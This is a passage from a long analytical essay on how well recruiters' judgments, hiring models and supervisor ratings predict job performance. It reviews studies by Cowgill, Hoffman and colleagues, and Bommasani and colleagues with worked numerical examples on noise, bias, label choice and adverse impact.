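| Top half on the recruiter's score | .60 | .19 |
| Top 10% on the recruiter's score | .41 | .13 |
| Top 1% on the recruiter's score | .31 | .10 |
| Top 10% on the recruiter's score plus an unrelated test of equal validity | .76 | .07 |

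The last row has the lowest correlation even though the recruiter's scores are less restricted than in the three rows above it. An applicant with a poor score from the recruiter could get the job only by doing very well on the test, so the hires with low recruiter scores have high test scores that make up for them. Most employers combine several judgments in this way. A weak correlation among hires therefore understates how good the recruiters are, and a correlation of .07 or .13 is not evidence that they add nothing.

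At the company Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences did not predict which interviewees got hired. There is reason for caution about this finding, because the recruiters passed only 5% of applicants, so even a sound preference would have been only weakly related to hiring among interviewees.

Most employers can't check how well their recruiters' judgments predict job performance. If the records show only whether each applicant was interviewed, every hire has the same entry, and there is no correlation to calculate. The employer needs graded scores from the time of screening, and many hires. With 100 hires and an observed correlation of .13, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −.07 to .32. Correcting for the selection of only the top 10% of applicants widens it to between −.16 and .63, a range that includes both recruiters with no predictive ability and recruiters better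 than any in the research.

*Inverse propensity weighting for evaluating employee assessments*, from Amazon, reweights the hires to resemble the applicant pool instead of correcting the correlation afterward. A model estimates each person's chance of being hired from details such as the résumé text. The method is similar to Li and colleagues' reweighting of interviewees and has the same weaknesses.

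### From interviews to résumés

None of these figures measures how well recruiters predict job performance from résumés. Sackett and colleagues give no average for human résumé screening, so using .19 for it would mean applying a result from a different task.

Résumé screening may predict job performance less well than interviews do, because an interviewer can ask follow-up questions and see how someone thinks, while a recruiter has half a minute and a list of past jobs. But the recruiter screens the whole applicant pool, which probably includes some people who plainly can't do the job, and spotting them is easier than ranking the finalists. A recruiter who never meets the applicants also can't be swayed by charm. It isn't obvious how these balance out, but I expect the lack of information to matter most.

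The closest research measures how well the facts on a résumé predict performance, rather than how well recruiters' opinions of those facts do. Recruiters often filter on years of experience, for example. The 1998 validity figure of .18 for experience came from comparing how long people had been in their current job with how well they did it, which is little help in choosing among applicants. Sackett and colleagues replaced it with .07, from a 2019 review of relevant experience gained before hiring. At that validity, an employer that hired the 10% of applicants with the most experience would gain only .12 of a standard deviation in performance over hiring at random.

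Biodata questionnaires predict job performance much better from similar facts (.22 to .38, depending on the scoring), so a person's history contains useful information. But the questionnaires ask everyone the same questions, while a recruiter has only what each applicant chose to write.

An older method, the "behavioral consistency" evaluation, comes closer to grading applications by hand. Raters score applicants' written accounts of past achievements. Schmidt and Hunter reported a validity of .45, which would make it one of the best methods available. Sackett and colleagues left it out of their ranking because the figure rests on five studies in a 1979 technical report that they could not find. If the figure is close to correct, people can judge written applications well when they have a scoring guide and the right material.

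### What the insurance agents' résumés predicted

Shafiq's insurance study tested whether the skills agents listed predicted reaching the sales milestone. It covered 10,362 agents who had either reached the milestone or had enough time to do so, and about 33% of them reached it. No skill significantly predicted success, 30 significantly predicted failure, and 70% of all the skills were associated with lower odds of success. Agents who listed 10 skills or fewer reached the milestone more often than those who listed more than 50 (36% against 23%).

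Many of the skills could be modestly useful even though none was a significant predictor. Because there were 3,597 tests, Shafiq set a very strict threshold to avoid false alarms. By my calculation, a skill listed by 100 agents would count as significant only if at least about 53 of them reached the milestone. The most promising skill with a reasonable sample was "Weddings". Of the 74 agents who listed it, 47% reached the milestone, which was not enough.

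The negative results may also be partly an artifact. Only one of the 92 agents who listed "Business Development" reached the milestone, which is so few that I suspect a quirk in the data. Shafiq acknowledges that recent hires succeeded less often, and that the software may have extracted more skills from their applications.

The finding that agents with insurance experience did worse is more reliable, since it held within both 2023 and 2025. The insurer's recruitment team had required that experience for years, according to Shafiq, yet only 21% of the agents had it on file. Either managers often waived the requirement or the software missed the experience. Frequent waivers would fit the idea that managers were choosier about newcomers to insurance.

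Shafiq calculates that enforcing the rule would have excluded 2,863 agents who went on to reach the milestone. That number overstates the loss, because the insurer would presumably have hired other people in their place. If the replacements had done as well as the experienced agents already there, it would have had about six fewer successes for every 100 people it replaced.

Shafiq founded and runs the company that sold the insurer its scoring system, and the data are not public. But the study also reports poor results for the product. Among agents hired before the insurer started using the scores, its overall score had an AUC of only .52, barely better than guessing.

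A model based on standard résumé keywords and how the agent found the job did slightly better, at .56. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly .12 with success, similar to the .07 for prior experience. The model learned its weights from the sales results, which recruiters don't have when they screen. Recruiters who relied on the same few facts would probably have done no better, though they may have noticed things in the résumés that the keywords left out.

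## Whether recruiters' inconsistency is noise, bias or information

No formula fitted to recruiters' judgments reproduces all of them. With a consistency of .8 in the lens model, the formula accounts for 64% (.8²) of the variation in the judgments. The copying view and its rival predict different validities for the same model because they rest on different assumptions about the other 36%.

Suppose a recruiter who usually rejects applicants with a gap in their work history invites one of them. Perhaps the recruiter was in a good mood, which is noise. Perhaps the applicant went to the recruiter's old school, which is bias, and the model can't detect it because the data don't record where recruiters studied. Or perhaps the applicant explained the gap convincingly over the phone, which is information. An employer could in principle tell these apart by showing recruiters the same files twice and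 tracking how the applicants did at work. The effect of mood would not repeat. The school and the phone call would affect both decisions, but only the phone call would help predict performance. Without such data, researchers must rely on theory and indirect evidence.

### Two kinds of candidate and a biased recruiter

An economist at Columbia, Cowgill (2019), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Machines*, argued that recruiters' noise can help a model to correct their bias. In his theory, a recruiter chooses between two kinds of candidate and can interview only one. The stronger kind passes the interview with probability p1 and the weaker kind with the lower probability p0. The recruiter earns a reward, r, if the interviewee passes, but also gets some private satisfaction, b, from choosing the weaker kind. A random shock, such as the weather or a sports result, pushes each choice one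 way or the other. The recruiter picks the stronger candidate when:

r × p1 + shock > r × p0 + b

The share of choices in which this happens is q. Cowgill considers recruiters who are biased enough that q is at most one half.

If p1 is .6, p0 is .4, r is 1 and b is .3, the recruiter picks the stronger candidate only when the shock exceeds .1. If the shocks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of .19, this happens 30% of the time. With a standard deviation of .80, it happens 45% of the time, so more noise gives stronger candidates more interviews.

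A developer now trains a model on the records. The label is 1 for candidates who got an interview and passed it, and 0 for everyone else. The developer can't see who had an interview. The stronger kind's average label is q × p1, since these candidates need both the interview and the pass, and the weaker kind's is (1 − q) × p0. The model always picks the kind with the higher average, so it picks the stronger kind only if:

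q × p1 > (1 − q) × p0, which is the same as q > p0 ÷ (p1 + p0)

In the example, the threshold is .4 ÷ 1.0 = .4. At q = .3, the averages are .18 for the stronger kind and .28 for the weaker, so the model always picks the weaker. The recruiter's interviewees passed 46% of the time (.18 + .28), but the model's interviewees pass 40% of the time. The recruiter's lapses had given some stronger candidates interviews, and the model keeps the recruiter's bias without the lapses. At q = .45, the averages are .27 and .22, so the model always picks the stronger kind and the success rate rises from 49% to 60%.

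Replacing the recruiter lowers the success rate from 48% to 40% just below the threshold and raises it from 48% to 60% just above it. The threshold depends on how different the candidates are. If they pass 80% and 20% of the time, q has to exceed only .2, but if they pass 42% and 40% of the time, it has to exceed .49. A little noise is therefore enough to correct a recruiter's largest mistakes, but small mistakes remain unless the recruiter chooses almost at random.

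Developers who choose a model by how well it fits past decisions may discard a more useful one. The model agrees with the recruiter's choice 70% of the time at q = .3 and makes hiring worse, but at q = .45 it makes hiring better while agreeing only 45% of the time.

Cowgill also considers interviewers who share the recruiter's bias against the stronger kind of candidate. If they fail a third of the stronger candidates who deserve to pass, the recorded pass rate for that kind falls from .6 to .4, the same as the weaker kind's. No amount of noise in the recruiter's choices can then reveal which kind is better. At q = .45, failing only about 19% of the stronger candidates who deserve to pass is enough to make the model prefer the weaker kind.

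Under this theory, an employer has reason to be careful about training a model on its best recruiters' decisions. Cowgill cites research suggesting that experts are more consistent than novices but more biased toward their own area of expertise. If so, their records contain few of the accidental experiments that a model needs, even if their judgments are better on average.

### Noise doesn't help if the label is the interview decision

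The correction works because the label includes an outcome. If the developer trains the model on the interview decision alone, the stronger kind's average label is q and the weaker kind's is 1 − q. As long as the recruiter picks the weaker kind more than half the time, the model always picks it. *Bias In, Bias Out?* proves more generally that the more biased a decision-maker is against a group, the lower a model trained on those decisions scores that group, and that random errors in the decisions do not change this result.

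The table compares three labels for the same candidates. Each pair of figures gives the average label for the stronger kind, then the weaker.

| Label | Averages at q = .3 | Success rate | Averages at q = .45 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviewed or not | .30, .70 | 40% | .45, .55 | 40% |
| Interviewed and passed, with everyone else a failure | .18, .28 | 40% | .27, .22 | 60% |
| Passed or not, interviewees only | .60, .40 | 60% | .60, .40 | 60% |
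| No model (the recruiter chooses) | – | 46% | – | 49% |

A decision-trained model hurts the employer more here when the recruiter is noisier. The loss is six percentage points at q = .3 and nine at q = .45, because the noisier recruiter had been interviewing more of the stronger candidates.

This is consistent with the older research in which models of judges beat the judges, because a model trained on decisions turns whatever the recruiter does most often into a fixed rule. Cowgill's candidates differ in one characteristic, and the recruiter usually prefers the wrong value of it. If the recruiter instead picked the stronger kind 80% of the time, 56% of interviewees would pass, and a model trained on the interview decisions would raise this to 60% by always picking the stronger kind. A real résumé has dozens of characteristics, and recruiters will be right about some and wrong about others,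 so the effect of removing noise depends on the balance between them.

*Bias In, Bias Out?* also puts the table's middle label among those that inherit bias, although Cowgill finds that it can correct bias. Both are right, because the stronger kind's average label falls as the recruiter's bias grows, from .27 to .18 in the example, but the ranking changes only when that average drops below the weaker kind's.

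Training only on interviewees gives the best result in the table. It needs no threshold, only enough interviews with the stronger kind of candidate to estimate their pass rate. But it assumes, as Cowgill states, that the recruiter sees nothing useful that is missing from the records. It also depends on the recruiter continuing to make some unusual choices, which serve as accidental experiments. These stop once a model screens everyone by a fixed rule.

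### The experiment with software engineers

Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested a model of this sort at a large company hiring software engineers in one location. The company had trained it on four years of applications for the job, counting an application as a success if it led to an offer and as a failure otherwise, as in the middle row of the table. The inputs included schools, past employers, listed skills and the words in the résumé. They came to more than a million variables, and training discarded most of them.

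About 40,000 people applied during roughly a year. The model gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer, and this group supplied about 30% of the company's hires from the pool. Cowgill randomly chose half of the 800 to get an interview automatically, while recruiters screened the other half as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the candidates knew about the experiment, and the company's records made it look as if a recruiter had picked everyone interviewed.

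Recruiters interviewed about half of the candidates they screened. Automatic interviews raised that share by about 30 percentage points, and most of the remaining candidates had already withdrawn. The extra 30 points are people the model approved and the recruiters would have rejected. To estimate how well these people did, Cowgill divided the difference in offers between the two halves of the experiment by the difference in interviews. For example, if each half had 400 people, the automatic half would have had 120 more interviews, and 44 more offers would mean that 37% of the extra interviews led to offers.

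The actual estimate was 37%. Cowgill reports that these candidates were 14% more likely to receive an offer than those chosen by both the model and the recruiters. This is a demanding comparison, since one would expect candidates chosen by both to do better than candidates chosen by only one. The extra candidates also accepted about 87% of their offers, a rate Cowgill gives as 15% above the comparison group's in one place and 18% in another. They were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated their pay.

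Once hired, they added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. Lines of code are a crude measure, because a good programmer may solve a problem with fewer of them. But colleagues reviewed each contribution, and the company did not reward people for writing more lines, so programmers had little reason to pad their work.

The experiment also tested whether recruiters had information that the model lacked. Recruiters looked at the candidates who were given interviews automatically, knowing that the model had approved them, and rated them from 1 to 5. When Cowgill used the ratings alone, they had some power to predict who would pass, but they added nothing once he included the model's score. They did not predict who would accept an offer. This suggests that the recruiters' judgment contained little extra information, but the test is weak because it covered only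 the top 2% of applicants by the model's ranking, and because recruiters who knew the model's decision may have set their own judgment aside. They agreed with the model on 85% of these candidates, compared with about 60% when they judged without knowing its decision.

The results support training on a label that includes offers, but they don't show that a model trained on interview decisions alone would do as well, or that noise caused the gain. Cowgill reports that the largest effects came from candidates whom recruiters seldom chose but treated inconsistently, which fits his theory. However, the "Heterogeneity" and "Role of Noise" sections of the 2020 draft, which should present the evidence, are empty. The draft also has placeholders instead of results for candidates whom only the recruiters liked, which would be the most direct comparison between the two methods.

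The company may simply have benefited from better weights. Cowgill found that a simple model with a few variables could reproduce 70% to 90% of the benefit. The study also covers one job at one company and remains unfinished. Cowgill (2023) still listed it as a working paper in his CV, and Cowgill (2026) does not include it among his selected publications or papers under review.

### What a recruiter might know

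Even modest private information can remove most of the gain in Cowgill's theory. Suppose the recruiter who interviews the stronger kind 45% of the time is also good at spotting promising individuals of either kind. The stronger candidates who get an interview pass 70% of the time instead of 60%, and the weaker ones pass 50% of the time instead of 40%. The recruiter's success rate is then .45 × .70 + .55 × .50 = 59%. A model that always picks the stronger kind still reaches 60%, because it can't tell which individuals are promising. Its advantage shrinks from 11 percentage points to one, and a recruiter slightly better at spotting promising individuals would beat it.

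This would not show up in the training records. The stronger interviewees passed 70% of the time, so a developer who trained a model on data about interviewees would expect its picks to pass at the same rate, but fewer would.

A recruiter may also have information about something other than a candidate's quality. In *Delegation in Hiring*, Cowgill and Perkowski (2024) studied outside recruiters who screen candidates for employers and must also anticipate which of them would accept an offer. Such a recruiter may pass over an excellent candidate who is unlikely to take the job. If a model's data omit the candidate's other options, the choice looks inconsistent. The recruiter's information is useful to an employer that wants to fill the post, but a researcher who checked it against performance ratings would find no value in it, because it has no bearing on how well the candidate would do the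 work.

### Managers who overrule a test

If managers override a hiring test because they know something it doesn't measure, the people they hire that way should do well. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015; revised in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018) tested this at 15 firms that hired for similar low-skilled service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-center work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills, personality and likely behavior at work. A testing company rated each applicant green, yellow or red, based on how earlier workers' answers related to their later performance. Managers saw the color but could hire whomever they liked.

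After adjusting for location, date and other factors, Hoffman and colleagues found that workers hired with the test stayed about 25% longer. Length of service matters a great deal in these jobs because the median worker left after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

The researchers measured how often each of 445 managers overruled the test. They counted an exception for each pair of applicants in which the manager hired the one with the worse color and not the other, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose a manager has three green and two yellow applicants for two jobs, and hires one of each. That makes two exceptions, because the yellow applicant was hired ahead of two greens. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so the exception rate is 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. The average rate was 22%.

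Managers who made more exceptions to test recommendations hired people who left sooner. At the same location and with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with about 6% shorter service. The gain from testing was also smaller where managers made more exceptions. It was about 26% at locations with an average exception rate and about 9% at locations one standard deviation above that.

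Managers may have been right to pass over greens if those in some pools were unusually weak. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager first passed over and then hired in a later month. These greens stayed about 4% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was clearer for reds. Greens and yellows who had been passed over stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the reds hired first. Managers might also have accepted shorter stays to get more productive workers, but the researchers found no sign of this in the six firms that recorded output per hour.

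The biggest gap in the data is that they don't include job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow applicant because every green one turned the job down seems to have overruled the test. The result held in pools with at least as many greens as hires, where this is less likely but still possible.

This study is good evidence that, in these jobs, managers' private information did not make up for their mistakes. It can't separate bias from noise, because managers who made exceptions at random would also end up with worse hires than those who followed a useful test. It also doesn't show that managers knew nothing, since a few good exceptions could be hidden among many poor ones. The managers were departing from a score trained on workers' later performance. A recruiter who departs from their own usual weighting could do better, because that weighting may be poor.

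The researchers warn that managers' private knowledge may be worth more in skilled and complex jobs. They cite three studies that point this way:

- Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017) found that managers' discretion over performance management can be valuable in a high-skilled service profession.
- Li and Agha (2015) found that reviewers of scientific proposals provide useful information that CVs and other measures don't contain.
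- Hoffman and Tadelis (2017) found that workers' opinions of their managers are related to hard outcomes in another skilled setting.

None of these studies concerns résumé screening, and the people making the judgments had much more information than a recruiter does. The studies are still a reason not to extend the call-center result to every job.

### Differences between the people who judge

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) examines what makes human ratings vary. The researchers recruited more than 3,000 applicants for three kinds of technology job in the United States. They had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool separately score the same 1,019 recorded interviews, and checked the applicants' careers a year later. The tool's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was.

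The recruiters' scores, and how well those scores predicted later careers, changed with the time of day, while the tool's stayed stable. This variation is noise in the strict sense, since the hour at which a recruiter watches a recording has nothing to do with the applicant. Recruiters also tended to score every answer much like the first and to give most people similar marks. These two habits could lower accuracy even in a recruiter who never varied, so a model trained on the recruiters' marks might learn some of the effects of these habits.

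The study is less informative about models trained on hiring decisions because it doesn't compare the tool with recruiters whose choices it had learned from. Finding a job also depends on other employers' decisions, so the result partly shows that the tool agreed with those employers more than the recruiters did. Even so, the recruiters watched the same recordings as the tool and predicted less well, which makes it harder to argue that what recruiters add in an interview is mostly information.

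Other differences are fairly stable within each person. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning-based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) reports a study in which people in the United States and India graded recorded job interviews from a set of 100 videos. Some graders saw the video, some heard only the sound and some read only the text. They also answered questionnaires about themselves, covering areas such as their skill with numbers, trust in their feelings and attitudes to authority. The researchers found systematic differences between graders and concluded that a model can account for some of them if the developer measures them during training. The testing company that supplied the videos employed two of the researchers and had the chance to review the paper.

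Cowgill treats differences between recruiters as a kind of noise, provided the company assigns applications at random. Some recruiters are more lenient than others, as at the company studied by Li and colleagues. Although a recruiter's leniency is a steady habit, random assignment makes it a matter of luck which applicants get a lenient recruiter. The differences between recruiters then create accidental experiments, just as one recruiter's changing moods do.

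A developer who knows which recruiter judged each application can remove part of the variation between recruiters before training. Suppose one recruiter gives an average score of 3 out of 5 and another gives 4, and the company assigned them similar applicants. Subtracting each recruiter's average from their scores makes a 4 from the first equal to a 5 from the second. If the company instead sent its weaker applicants to the first recruiter, the same subtraction would erase a real difference between the two groups of applicants.

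## Whether performance ratings are a sounder label

In research on hiring methods, job performance usually means a supervisor's rating. An employer that trains a model on ratings instead of recruiters' decisions therefore replaces one group's opinions with another's. Supervisors have watched the person work, which gives them a large advantage over a recruiter who spent half a minute on a résumé. But they may also have helped hire the worker, like the worker, or share the recruiter's tastes.

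### A cashier's work and three ways to mismeasure it

In a 1988 study that Sackett and colleagues cite, supermarket cashiers' scanning rates, in items per minute, correlated .80 on average between one week and another. Part of the difference between two cashiers in any single week is therefore luck, such as a run of customers with loose vegetables. More data reduce this unreliability, and the average over four weeks had a reliability of .95.

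The scanning rate also leaves out much of what a store wants from a cashier, such as correct change and courtesy, a problem psychologists call criterion deficiency. Criterion contamination is the opposite problem, where the measure includes something other than performance. A cashier who always works Saturdays, when families fill their carts, may scan faster than an equally good colleague on Tuesday mornings. More weeks of data won't fix either problem, because the till doesn't record courtesy and the first cashier will still work Saturdays.

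A supervisor's rating can take courtesy into account, so it is less deficient than the scanning rate, but it is more open to contamination. SIOP's *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), a teaching note, lists several influences on ratings, including whether the supervisor likes the worker and whether the two share an ethnicity. Its example of contamination is a supervisor who rates a worker's decisions after learning that the worker got a top score on a reasoning test. Hiring software creates the same risk, because a manager who saw "94% match" next to an applicant's name may be influenced by that number when rating the person a year later. If so, an employer that checks the model against those ratings will overestimate its accuracy.

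Brogden and Taylor described these faults in 1950 in *The theory and classification of criterion bias*. They wrote that psychologists in the wartime testing programs knew how much depended on the measure of success but had given "little attention and less effort" to the problems of constructing one. They also described two other faults. Scale unit bias occurs when equal steps on the scale are not equal steps in performance, such as when moving from "good" to "excellent" takes far more improvement than moving from "fair" to "good". Distortion occurs when a measure combines the right elements in the wrong proportions, such as by giving speed nine times the weight of accuracy. Austin and Villanova (1992), in *The Criterion Problem*, begin their history of the underlying problem in 1917.

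The best-known bias in ratings is halo, the tendency to let a general impression of someone influence every specific judgment. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports the psychologist Edward Thorndike's figures for one judge who rated 137 aviation cadets. The judge's ratings of intelligence correlated .51 with the ratings of physique, .58 with leadership and .64 with character. The cadets' actual intelligence and physique are unlikely to have been so closely related.

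Ratings of different parts of a job overlap partly because people who are good at one part are often good at others. Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005) combined 90 years of studies in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?* and found a common factor in the ratings even after controlling for halo and three other sources of error.

Halo can also make a rating form look more reliable than it is. Suppose a form has eight items, and supervisors' answers to any two of them correlate .60. The usual formula for internal consistency gives the total a reliability of 8 × .60 ÷ (1 + 7 × .60) = .92, even if each supervisor has given one opinion eight times. Sackett and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reliability by the agreement between two supervisors.

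### How far supervisors agree

Two supervisors who rate the same worker agree only moderately. For years, researchers used an average correlation of .52 between their ratings, from the 1996 review *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) covers 132 samples and reports a higher average of .65, with .57 for managers and .68 for other workers. It uses a method that keeps the largest studies from dominating the average.

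These revisions change the size of the usual correction for unreliable ratings. For a manager's job, an observed correlation of .20 becomes .29 with the 2022 figure and .26 with the published one.

The 1996 review also found that one supervisor's ratings of a worker at different times agree more closely than different supervisors' ratings do. A supervisor who gives a worker a low mark in March will probably do so again in June, while a colleague might give a high one both times. *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings* objects to the usual correction because that correction treats disagreement between raters as random error, when much of it reflects steady differences between them.

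Some estimates of how much a rating depends on the worker are much lower. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a 2000 study by Scullen and colleagues, in which the person being rated accounted for only 21–25% of the variance in ratings. If so, even a perfect measure of the worker would correlate only about .50 (√.25) with a single rating, and a modest correlation with ratings would make a selection test look worse than it is. This argument assumes that the test is related only to the part of the rating that reflects performance. If the test is also related to whatever contaminates the rating, the correlation may make the test look better than it is.

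Performance ratings agree only loosely with counted output. Bommer and colleagues (1995) combined studies that had both measures for the same workers and found an average correlation of .39 after corrections. For cashiers, a correlation of this size could mean that supervisors misjudge speed, or that they rightly give credit for courtesy. The correlation alone isn't enough to tell whether the ratings reflect things other than performance or the count leaves out part of it.

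### Managers who rate the people they chose

People tend to judge the results of their own choices kindly, which psychologists call escalation bias. *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations* (Angelovski, Brandts and Solà, 2015) describes two early studies of it. In the first, from 1982, participants in a classroom exercise promoted one of three candidates to store manager and then read that this person was doing badly. They still recommended higher pay and forecast better sales for the manager than participants who had been told that a predecessor made the choice.

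The second study, by Schoorman (1988), used supervisors' ratings of their real employees at a large public organization. Compared with employees they had no part in hiring, supervisors gave higher ratings to those they had wanted to hire and somewhat lower ratings to those hired against their advice. But the study had no independent measure of the employees' work, so the supervisors may simply have been right about whom to hire.

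Angelovski and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment that included such a measure. Each participant playing a manager read personality questionnaires from six potential employees and recommended one. The manager's team then consisted of that person, another whom the manager had not recommended, and a third who had been on the team from the start. All three employees answered questions about a two-page business case. The manager rated the answers, as did the other employees and three outside experts.

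Managers rated the people they had chosen higher than the experts did, or the people they had passed over lower. Financial incentives and experience with the task made managers harsher, which shifted the bias from overrating the people they had chosen to underrating the people they had passed over, but did not remove it. In three of the four versions of the experiment, the third employee's ratings also favored the manager's choice, so an employer that adds co-workers' ratings to balance a manager's may be adding more of the same bias.

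Laboratory studies disagree about whether managers underrate the people they passed over. In *Bias in performance ratings* (2008), 210 participants chose one of two candidates for a sales job. Those who later rated the person they had chosen were too generous, but those who rated the person they had rejected were not too harsh. A short exercise may exaggerate this bias, since real managers see a year of work, or understate it, since they have reputations to protect.

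The effect matters most for a model when a manager has hired some of the team and inherited the rest. Suppose a manager who likes rowers chose ten of the team, six of them rowers, and inherited ten more, two of them rowers. He rates everyone's work fairly, then adds .4 of a point to the rating of each person he chose. Six of the eight rowers and four of the 12 others get this bonus, which raises the average rating by .30 for the rowers and .13 for the others. A model trained on these ratings will predict higher ratings for rowers, even if their work is no better.

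Kleinberg and colleagues describe a case where later records do expose an earlier bias. If teachers write weaker recommendation letters for one racial group, an algorithm with access to race can detect that members of this group earn better college grades than other students with similar letters. This works because the teachers do not set the college grades. It would not work if the same person did both, which is roughly the position of a manager who both hires and rates employees.

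### A trait that predicts the rating but not the work

A simple example shows how a useless trait can look valid. Suppose a supervisor's rating is the sum of three unrelated things:

rating = true performance + ½ × trait + error

The trait might be a sporting background, which recruiters and supervisors both like but which has no bearing on the work. Suppose the rating is the sum of performance, half the trait and an error, where performance and the trait each have a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of .75. The variance of the rating is then 1 + (½)² + .75 = 2. The trait's correlation with the rating is ½ ÷ √2 = .35, although its correlation with performance is 0.

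The usual correction for unreliability makes this worse. If two supervisors like the trait equally, both sets of ratings reflect performance and the trait, which together account for 1.25 of the total variance of 2, so the ratings correlate .625. Dividing .35 by √.625 gives .45, and the useless trait now has a higher validity than structured interviews. The correction counts whatever two supervisors agree on as performance, including a taste they share.

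As with recruiters, averaging ratings across supervisors removes only the preferences they don't share. The table shows the correlation between one supervisor's favorite trait and the average rating, first when every supervisor likes that trait and then when each likes a different, unrelated one.

| Number of supervisors averaged | All like the same trait | Each likes a different trait |
|---|---|---|
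| 1 | .35 | .35 |
| 2 | .39 | .20 |
| 10 | .43 | .05 |

When supervisors share a preference for a trait, averaging their ratings cancels their individual errors but not the preference, so the trait falsely appears more predictive of performance with each supervisor added. Supervisors who have worked at the same company for years and were hired by similar managers seem likely to share some preferences.

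Suppose a developer trains a model on one supervisor's ratings, with two inputs: the trait and a test score that is unrelated to the trait and correlates .30 with performance. Given plenty of data, the model puts a weight of .30 on the test and .50 on the trait. Its scores correlate .41 with the ratings but only .15 with true performance, half the correlation of the test alone.

The calculation assumes that the people with ratings are a fair sample of applicants. If the employer hired partly on the trait, the trait will look less useful among the hires than .35 suggests.

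### Current employees as the label

Some vendors avoid ratings by treating current employees as examples of success. The hiring company pymetrics had applicants play 12 or 16 short online games that measured traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics built a model for each client. The positive examples were at least 50 current employees in the role, chosen by the client, and the negative examples were random profiles from pymetrics' database.

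Most people in the second group, the random profiles, had presumably never done the job, and none had done it badly. Suppose 70% of a bank's analysts respond quickly in a game, compared with 40% of the random profiles. If the training data has equal numbers of each, the model gives a quick player a .70 ÷ (.70 + .40) = .64 chance of being an analyst and a slow player a .30 ÷ (.30 + .60) = .33 chance. The standard cut-off was .5, so the model recommends only the quick player.

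Quick responses may be common among the analysts because they help with the work. But recruiters may also have favored quick people, quick people may be more likely to apply to banks, or the job may have trained them to respond quickly. The training data would look the same in every case. A client could put forward only its best-rated analysts, but anything the whole staff have in common would still distinguish them from the people in the database. With only 50 employees, some differences would also arise by chance. Among 100 irrelevant features that each occur in 40% of people, about three would turn up in 12 or fewer of the 50, or in 28 or more.

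Bommasani and colleagues obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. For the average position, the models recommended 58% of applicants, and the researchers think employers very likely rejected the rest.

They checked for adverse impact, the American legal term for a selection method that passes one group at a much lower rate than another. By the usual rule, a method has adverse impact if a group's pass rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, so no group fell below the 80% threshold.

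Pooling applications across jobs can hide racial differences within each job. *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. If the tool recommends 70% of Black applicants for warehouse jobs and 30% for finance jobs, but 50% of white applicants for each, both groups have a pooled rate of 50% when half of each group's applications go to each kind of job.

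Bommasani and colleagues therefore tested each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 people from a group had reported their race.

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact against the group | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
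| Extra recommendations if the group had passed at the highest group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

These counts account for the large number of tests, some of which would show a gap by chance. They are probably too low, because only about 40% of applicants reported their race. Pymetrics tried to remove such gaps when it built each model, and the games contained no names or schools, but gaps remained.

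### Repeated rejection

In the same records, 10% of people who applied for four positions got no recommendation. If every application had carried an independent 41.8% chance of rejection, about 3% would have been rejected for all four. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rejection rate, and still found more people rejected for every position than chance would produce. Among people who applied for exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

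One cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one bad performance counted against them at every client they applied to in that time. In 42 cases, positions at different companies used the same model, so a rejection from one guaranteed a rejection from the other.

Applying more widely helped. When the researchers had pymetrics score 939 applicants on 495 models, each applicant was recommended by at least 52. But applicants would have to apply for about 25 positions similar to those they had chosen to bring their chance of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%. If the decisions were independent, ten would be enough.

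Bommasani and colleagues contrast this with an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American employers. Rejections in that experiment were close to independent, so Bommasani and colleagues suggest that correlated rejection may come from relying on one vendor. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the earlier researchers designed their résumés to be equally appealing, while real applicants differ in ability. Some real applicants would be rejected everywhere even if each employer judged them separately and well.

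The study is strong evidence about who got through, but it can't show whether the models chose good workers. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent measure of the applicants' quality or the models' validity. Adverse impact doesn't measure validity, since a lottery would have neither, while a highly valid model could still pass groups at different rates. Repeated rejection is also ambiguous, because the models could have rejected the same applicants either because those applicants were weak or because every model used the same flawed games.

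### When a flawed rating is still the better label

Supporters of outcome training can accept all these faults and still prefer ratings to screening decisions. In the example with the useless trait, the rating has a correlation of .71 (1 ÷ √2) with true performance, much higher than the correlation for any recruiter's judgment. The supervisor's taste contaminates the rating, but most of what the supervisor knows comes from seeing the person's work.

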